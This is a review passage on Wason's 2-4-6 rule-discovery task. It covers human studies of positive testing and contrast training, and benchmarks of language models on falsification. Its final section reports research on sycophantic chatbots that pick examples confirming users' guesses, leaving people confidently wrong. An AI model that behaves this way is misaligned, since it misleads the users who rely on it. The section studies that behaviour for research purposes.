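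Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses*, considered an extreme kind of rarity, in which each hypothesis predicts exactly one next event in a sequence. Suppose the sequence begins 2, 4, 6, and someone gives a probability of 0.6 to "add two", which predicts 8, and 0.3 to "add the last two numbers", which predicts 10. Asking whether 8 comes next has a 0.4 chance of refuting "add two", because a "no" would refute it. Asking whether 10 comes next has only a 0.3 chance, because only a "yes" would refute it. Austerweil and Griffiths proved that testing the prediction of the most probable hypothesis is the best way both to refute that hypothesis and to gain information. They assumed that people make predictions by Bayesian inference (revising probabilities as evidence comes in) and test the hypothesis they think most probable, and four experiments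 supported both assumptions. The proof does not cover Wason's task, where a rule such as "increasing numbers" allows infinitely many triples.

Perfors and Navarro (2009), in *Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse*, came closer to Wason's situation by supposing that there are many possible rules and the learner has only a few in mind. They compared the task to twenty questions. If there are 32 equally likely rules, a question whose answer is "yes" under half of them leaves 16 whatever the answer. A question whose answer is "yes" under only one rule will probably eliminate just that one.

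Perfors and Navarro call a rule sparse if it fits only a small proportion of cases. If most rules are sparse, a question chosen blindly fits too few of them. The learner can partly correct this by choosing a question that fits the rules they have in mind. Perfors and Navarro's simulation used 128 random rules, each fitting about a fifth of the possible questions, and the learner could think of seven rules at a time. On average, a question that fitted all seven would fit about 31 of the 128 rules, while one that fitted none of the seven would fit about 24. Positive testing eliminated rules faster than negative testing and almost matched the best strategy available to a learner with such limited memory.

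To find out whether people's rules are sparse, Perfors and Navarro asked 16 people to list rules that pick out numbers between 1 and 1,000. They got 70 different rules. Of those that at least two people listed, 83 per cent covered a fifth of the numbers or less. *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy* (Navarro and Perfors, 2011) offers an explanation. A good category groups things that are more like one another than like everything else. The average similarity within a large category is usually middling because it covers so many pairs, whereas a small category can be exceptionally good or bad. People who keep only the good categories will therefore keep mostly small ones.

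These results make positive testing look sensible for someone exploring an unfamiliar field, but they also assume that the rules are independent of one another. Perfors and Navarro acknowledged that a learner who can exploit connections between rules may do better, but thought that the 2-4-6 task offered no easy way to do so. Yet the most important guesses in that task are closely connected. In the series "consecutive even numbers", "increasing by two", "increasing by equal steps" and "increasing", each rule covers every triple that fits the one before. The triple 8-10-12 fits all four, so proposing it eliminates none of them. The triple 5-10-15 fits only the last two, so either answer eliminates two rules, and it is a negative test for someone who believes the rule is "increasing by two". Navarro and Perfors conceded in 2011 that positive testing fails in Wason's example.

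Their analysis also implies that, as fewer rules remain, people should move from positive tests to tests that divide the possibilities more evenly. They cite the 1978 study by Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney as evidence that people do better when they try to confirm first and disconfirm later. Tweney and his colleagues found no such advantage in their experiment on timing in Wason's task.

### Does the seed triple mislead people?

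Every participant starts from 2-4-6, an example the experimenter chose. In *When Participants Are Not Misled They Are Not so Bad After All* (2002), Van der Henst, Rossi and Schroyens argued that this is a large part of the difficulty. Listeners normally assume that a speaker's example is relevant. The philosopher Paul Grice had proposed that cooperative speakers give no more information than the occasion requires, but an experimenter who illustrates "increasing numbers" with three evenly spaced even numbers gives more. Like Wason, Van der Henst and colleagues suspected that "increasing numbers" seems too easy an answer to participants.

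The way an experimenter chooses an example can affect how strongly it supports one rule over another. If the experimenter picks at random from the triples of whole numbers from 1 to 10 that fit the rule, the chance of picking 2-4-6 is 1 in 6 under "increasing by two" and 1 in 120 under "increasing", so seeing it should multiply the odds in favour of the narrower rule by 20. If the experimenter instead draws 2-4-6 at random from all 1,000 triples and reports only that it fits, it favours neither rule, because it would fit both.

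Van der Henst and his colleagues compared roughly these two situations, although they based their prediction on a theory of communication, not on this arithmetic. They tested 58 psychology students at the University of Caen. Half received Wason's usual instructions. The other half first played with a computer "jackpot" that seemed to produce random triples. After five goes, the experimenter explained the task and asked the student to play once more to see whether the new triple would fit the rule. The experimenters had rigged this go to give 2-4-6, and the student learned that it fitted.

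In the usual version, 24 per cent of students got the rule right at their first announcement, close to Wason's figure, compared with 55 per cent in the jackpot version. Among the students who eventually found the rule, those in the jackpot group tried more triples for each announcement (8.15 on average against 6.11), and a larger share of their triples had unequal steps.

The difference is large for such a small change, but the jackpot both removed the experimenter's choice and showed students five other triples. If these looked irregular, students may have got the idea of trying irregular ones from them. A control group that saw the same five triples and then received 2-4-6 from the experimenter would have separated the two effects.

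The second experiment, with 120 students at the University of Leuven, was designed to make "increasing numbers" an answer worth looking for. Students worked at computers and could announce only one rule. For 58 of them, the numbers were cars that a trainee called Bert had sold in three successive months, and the rule was the garage owner's condition for hiring him. In this group, 29.3 per cent found the rule, compared with 3.2 per cent of the 62 students who had the plain version. This is weaker evidence that people test well when nothing misleads them, because the story may have supplied the answer. Anyone can guess that a garage owner wants sales to rise, and the Bert group proposed only 3.73 triples on average.

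### What is left of Wason's charge

Proposing 8-10-12 to test "increasing by two" was not a mistake in itself. A "no" would have refuted the guess, and the "yes" ruled out many rivals, such as "numbers that add up to twelve". Farris and Revlin (1989) point out in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* that solving the task does not strictly require a disconfirmation strategy. Someone who moves from one guess to a broader one, and makes a positive test of each, can reach the rule without trying to refute any of them.

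The mistake was announcing a rule after testing only triples that fit it. Triples like 8-10-12 fit both "increasing by two" and "increasing numbers", so proposing more of them doesn't change the odds between the two rules. Klayman and Ha, who defend positive testing, observe that people often became quite confident after positive tests alone, and that this confidence was usually unfounded in Wason's task. *A simpler way to think about positive test bias*, a post on an internet forum, describes the missing step as asking how one could test whether a hypothesis is "too strong", meaning too narrow.

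The misleading example partly excuses this confidence. A student who assumed that the experimenter had chosen 2-4-6 to be helpful had a reason to favour a narrow rule before proposing anything. But the later "yes" answers gave no further reason to favour that rule over broader ones. The excuse is also weaker for the nine students who gave another wrong rule after one was rejected.

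## Helping people and language models find the rule, 1993 to 2026

Tweney and his colleagues found in 1980 that people solve the 2-4-6 task far more often when they look for two rules, called DAX and MED, but could not explain why. Psychologists began testing explanations in the 1990s. Researchers have since turned one explanation into a method people can learn, and have tried both the method and the DAX/MED wording on language models.

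### Why looking for two rules helps

Wharton, Cheng and Wickens argued in 1993 that the wording works because the two goals are complementary. A triple with unequal steps, such as 1-2-10, can be both a positive test of someone's guess about MED and a negative test of their guess about DAX. In their experiments, the wording helped only participants who knew that the two rules were complementary.

In other experiments, the DAX and MED wording helped even when the two rules were not complementary. Vallee-Tourangeau and New report that Vallee-Tourangeau, Austin and Rankin found this in 1995, when they told some participants that a triple could be DAX, MED or neither. Gale and Ball got a similar result in 2003.

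Vallee-Tourangeau, Austin and Rankin pointed instead to the variety of triples that people try. They counted how many triples rose in unequal steps and how many kinds of triple got a "no". There are eight such kinds, because the second and third numbers can each be higher than, lower than or the same as the number before, and only one of the nine resulting patterns fits "increasing numbers". The DAX/MED wording raised both counts. Gale and Ball objected that this account describes what people do under the new wording but doesn't explain why.

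Vallee-Tourangeau and New suggested that people look for triples outside the rule when they have a use for them. They tested 62 students with a version in which the three numbers were amounts of three chemicals. Half the students read that the mixture 2-4-6 had killed a plague-carrying rat, and were asked to find out which mixtures were lethal. The other half read that 2-4-6 had killed a parasite but also the elephant calf that carried it, which gave them a reason to want mixtures that were not lethal. The rule for lethal mixtures was "increasing numbers" in both stories. Eight of the 31 students who read the rat story found it, compared with 16 of the 31 who read the calf story. The calf group tried more triples (12.3 on average against 7.5), and 62 per cent of those triples fell outside the rule, compared with 33 per cent in the rat group. But the calf group tried only slightly more rising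 triples with unequal steps, the kind that should matter most if Wharton and his colleagues were right.

In *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task* (2006), Gale and Ball concluded that the DAX/MED wording helps by leading people to propose at least one descending triple. Their explanation relies on contrast classes, the alternatives that come to mind when one rules something out. In *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (2023), Branchini, Burro and Bianchi give the example that someone who hears John is not drinking coffee imagines him with tea or hot chocolate, not whisky. In the same way, 6-4-2 is an obvious counterpart to 2-4-6, and learning that it is MED draws attention to the direction of the numbers.

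To test this, Gale and Ball gave 43 psychology students the DAX/MED wording with an example of each kind. The DAX example was always 2-4-6, and the MED example was 6-4-2 for 23 students and 4-4-4 for the other 20. Everyone proposed ten triples and then had one guess at the rules. Seventeen students given 6-4-2 (74 per cent) found the DAX rule, compared with only four given 4-4-4 (20 per cent). Some of the others in the 4-4-4 group guessed that DAX meant three different numbers.

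In *Contrast class cues and performance facilitation in a hypothesis-testing task*, Gale and Ball (2012) also tried 9-8-1, which descends but differs from 2-4-6 in other ways, such as its unequal steps. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) gives the success rates as about 75 per cent with 6-4-2, 34 per cent with 9-8-1 and 20 per cent with 4-4-4.

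The experiment with ten triples counts against the rival explanations, because everyone proposed the same number of triples and successful students did not propose more kinds than the rest. Successful students did propose more descending triples (3.81 on average, against 1.36 for the rest), and nobody found the rule without proposing at least one. Proposing one was not enough by itself, since only four of the ten students in the 4-4-4 group who did so found the rule.

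However, the 6-4-2 example may have improved the students' guesses more than their testing. Only a rising triple with unequal steps can distinguish "increasing numbers" from "increasing by equal steps". The 21 successful students proposed an average of 0.71 such triples, so at least six proposed none and announced the right rule without evidence against equal steps. The contrast with 6-4-2 probably made "increasing" the most obvious rule to write down.

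Gale and Ball explained the effect with a model that Oaksford and Chater had proposed in 1994 for the standard task, in which people change one property of their guess at a time. A participant who believes in "even numbers going up by two" considers "odd numbers going up by two" and tries 3-5-7. The "yes" shows that both ideas are too narrow, so the participant forms a new guess from what 2-4-6 and 3-5-7 have in common, "going up by two". The participant then reverses the direction and tries 6-4-2. Each triple is a positive test of the altered guess and a negative test of the original one, so people can disprove their guesses without giving up positive testing.

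### Training people to think in opposites

Branchini and her colleagues turned contrast into a general method. Their training uses shapes to avoid giving hints about numbers. If the example is three shapes with straight sides, the learner should try three with curved sides. If these also fit the rule, straight sides are irrelevant, and the learner moves on to another property.

The method suits 2-4-6 very well. The numbers are even, so one tries 1-3-5 and gets a "yes". The steps are equal, so one tries 2-4-10 and gets another "yes". The numbers go up, so one tries 6-4-2 and gets a "no". Of the three properties, only the direction matters. This advice is much more specific than Tweney and his colleagues' instruction to disconfirm guesses, because it covers which triples to try and how to interpret the answers.

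In the 2023 study of 120 people, the trained group did better than the untrained group. But the training had also made people list the properties of 2-4-6, which might have helped by itself. In 2025, Branchini and colleagues therefore divided 180 people into three equal groups. One learned to think in opposites, one learned only to list properties and use them to make triples, and one had no training. Everyone could announce a rule up to three times. In the opposites group, 78 per cent found the rule, compared with 38 per cent of those who listed properties and 37 per cent of those without training.

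The advantage appeared at the first announcement. People in the opposites group also proposed fewer triples before each announcement than untrained people, although those who found the rule took longer to find it. The opposites group proposed descending triples sooner and more often than the other groups, but did not propose triples with unequal steps more often. This agrees with Gale and Ball's emphasis on direction.

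The group that listed properties is not quite a neutral comparison, because its members had to use each property they noticed to make the next triple, which steered them towards triples resembling 2-4-6. The experiment shows that listing properties in this way doesn't help, but it doesn't show that using opposites is better than other ways of varying a triple. Adding a group told only to change one property at a time would have tested that.

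### Language models and number rules

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the task to eleven language models released in 2024 and 2025. Six wrote out a passage of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before answering: Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and three sizes of Qwen3. The five that did not were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and the same three Qwen3 models with the traces switched off, counted as separate models.

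Each model played 80 games, with hidden rules such as "descending" and "all cube numbers". The seed triple always fitted at least four of the rules, so it did not reveal the answer. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated a guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted. It never learned whether the guess was right, and a game counted as a success if any guess was correct. The models therefore never had to decide whether they knew enough to announce a rule, a decision most of Wason's students got wrong.

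Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's index by dividing the number of negative tests by the number of positive ones. They compared each triple only with the guess stated just before it, whereas Wason had also compared triples with earlier reasons. Without help, all eleven models scored below 1, meaning they made more positive tests than negative ones. Their success rates ranged from 6 per cent for the smallest Qwen3 model without traces to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

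Models with a higher index tended to succeed more often, but factors other than negative testing clearly matter too. Switching on the reasoning traces raised the success rates of all three Qwen3 models while lowering their index. The largest model's success rate rose from 33 to 41 per cent, and its index fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two aids as written instructions, one based on thinking in opposites and the other on the DAX/MED wording. Average success rates were as follows:

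| Models | No aid | Opposites | DAX/MED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning traces | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning traces | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The rise from 42 to 56 per cent in the paper's summary covers only the models with traces and averages the two aids. The DAX/MED wording lowered success in three of the five models without traces. The biggest drop, from 33 to 10 per cent, was in the largest Qwen3 model. All eight of that model's remaining successes were first guesses, made before it had tested any triples.

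The DAX/MED instructions also differed from those given to people. Gale and Ball told their students that there were two rules and left them to work out how the two were related. Jhaveri and colleagues told the models that MED triples were those that did not fit the DAX rule. A model could therefore state the MED rule by putting "not" in front of its DAX guess, without looking for anything that MED triples had in common.

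Much of the difficulty seems to lie in thinking of the right rule. In a further check, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models, with traces, a list of possible rules and told them that all were equally likely. Success without an aid rose to between 69 and 79 per cent, even though the models could now test only four triples. Thinking in opposites raised the middle-sized model's index from 0.87 to 1.91 but did not change its success rate.

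Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the habit permanent by fine-tuning Qwen3 models (training them further) on games that Qwen3 models had played with the opposites instructions. The largest model then solved 64 per cent of games without any instructions, up from 41 per cent. The smallest rose from 21 to 35 per cent after training on its own games, a gain that just missed statistical significance, and to 59 per cent after training on the largest model's games.

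Jhaveri and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to other problems. In the Blicket test, a player places objects on a machine to work out which of them switch it on and by what rule. The largest model improved from 57 to 77 per cent after training on its own number games, but the smallest hardly changed (32 to 34 per cent). On difficult mathematics problems, where the models had up to five more attempts after a wrong answer, the smallest model improved more. Its final score rose from 33 to 60 per cent on one set and from 30 to 40 per cent on another, while the largest model's gains were small and not significant. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the largest model had less room to improve. They did not give the mathematics problems to a model trained on games played without the opposites instructions, so the smallest model's gain might come from practice at revising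 answers over many rounds rather than from the instructions.

### Categories in place of numbers

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) pointed out in *FALSIFYBENCH* that Jhaveri and colleagues had not recorded whether a model's guess was narrower than the hidden rule, broader than it, or overlapping with it. Klayman and Ha had shown that this relation determines which kind of test can expose a mistake. Bertolazzi and colleagues designed games in which the first guess would usually be too narrow. They also wanted to avoid numbers, since the 2-4-6 task had probably appeared in the models' training text.

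In these games the hidden rule is a broad category, such as "animal", and the three examples come from a narrower one, such as "vertebrate". The player has 20 turns. On each turn it either proposes three more things and states its current guess, or makes a final guess. A second copy of the same model acts as the experimenter. Twelve models, released in 2025 and early 2026, played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat did best with 75 per cent, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68 and GLM-5 with 58. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the models without extended reasoning, at 41 per cent, and GPT-5-Nano came last with 12. The others were GPT-5-Mini, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-9B, MiniMax-M2.5, Llama-4-Maverick, Mistral-Small-24B and Kimi-K2.5. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores do not measure what the best systems can do now.

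Models that used a larger share of negative tests tended to succeed more often. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the success rate and the share of positive tests was −0.779, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Only 27 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66 to 82 per cent for the models without extended reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues also had GPT-5-Mini classify how each guess related to the hidden rule. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns, as intended.

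Most models also made more positive tests in the games they lost than in those they won, so differences in overall ability cannot be the whole explanation. But success was lowest and positive testing most common when the rule was "artifact". A category whose members have little in common may make it hard both to find the rule and to think of a good negative test.

In 92 per cent of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it made at least one guess about the words rather than the things they named, such as "all items start with the letter a". This may be partly because lost games could run to 20 turns, while wins took 5.6 on average, so the model had much more time to make odd guesses when it lost.

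### When a chatbot chooses the triples

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used the task to study sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. They argued that a chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational person by picking examples that fit what the person already believes.

Suppose a person has seen some evidence d₀, here the triple 2-4-6, and gives each possible rule h a probability p(h | d₀). The person tells the chatbot one guess, h\*, chosen according to these probabilities, and the chatbot supplies a new triple d₁. By Bayes' rule, the person's new belief in each rule is proportional to p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀). If the triples are a random sample from the true rule, repeating this leads to the truth, provided that the true rule is among those the person considers. If the chatbot samples from the triples that fit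 h\*, the average result is

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

where E stands for the average over all the guesses the person might have offered and all the triples the chatbot might have supplied in reply. On average, then, belief in each rule is the same as before.

An example shows why this is still harmful. Suppose a person thinks "consecutive even numbers, ascending" and "any three even numbers" are equally likely. Among whole numbers from 1 to 10, three triples fit the narrow rule and 125 fit the broad one. If the person offers the narrow rule, the chatbot might reply with 4-6-8, which has a probability of 1/3 under the narrow rule and 1/125 under the broad one. The person's belief in the narrow rule then rises from 50 to about 98 per cent. If the person offers the broad rule, the chatbot's triple will almost certainly break the narrow rule, and belief in the narrow rule will drop to zero.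 Average belief in the narrow rule is still 50 per cent, but about half of such people are now nearly sure of it, whether or not it is true.

They mistakenly treat the chatbot's triples as a random sample of those that fit the true rule. Someone who knew the chatbot had picked the triples to match the guess would learn nothing from them about which rule is right.

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with 557 people online and the model GPT-5.1-Chat. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants did not propose triples. In each of three rounds, they saw a triple, wrote down a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The first triple was 2-4-6 and the chatbot supplied the other two, in one of five ways:

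| Version | How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | from a fixed list of random even triples | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | to break the guess but fit the rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | no instructions on triples, but told to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | to fit both the guess and the rule | 8.4% |
| Default | no instructions on triples | 5.9% |

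People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot. Their confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points between the first and last rounds. Average confidence fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming version but rose by 9.5 in the confirming version and by 5.4 with the default chatbot.

The evidence about confidence is stronger than the evidence about finding the rule. Batista and Griffiths predicted that people would find the rule less often with confirming triples than with disconfirming ones, but the difference between 8.4 and 14.1 per cent was not significant (p = .143). The disconfirming triples may not have been varied enough. The paper's example of a disconfirming triple for the guess "increases by 2" is 2-8-14, which still rises in equal steps, whereas a random triple can disprove several narrow guesses at once.

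More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group. If those who left were the most confused, the random group's success rate is too high. But even if a fifth of that group had left and all of them would have failed, about 24 per cent would still have found the rule, four times the default chatbot's rate.

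Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot acted much like one instructed to confirm people's guesses. The similar results are consistent with this, but they do not show that the chatbot was trying to please anyone. They also suggest that a language model may tend to produce examples that continue the conversation's pattern, and after 2-4-6 the most natural continuation is something like 8-10-12. The agreeable version, which was instructed to flatter, had twice the default version's success rate.
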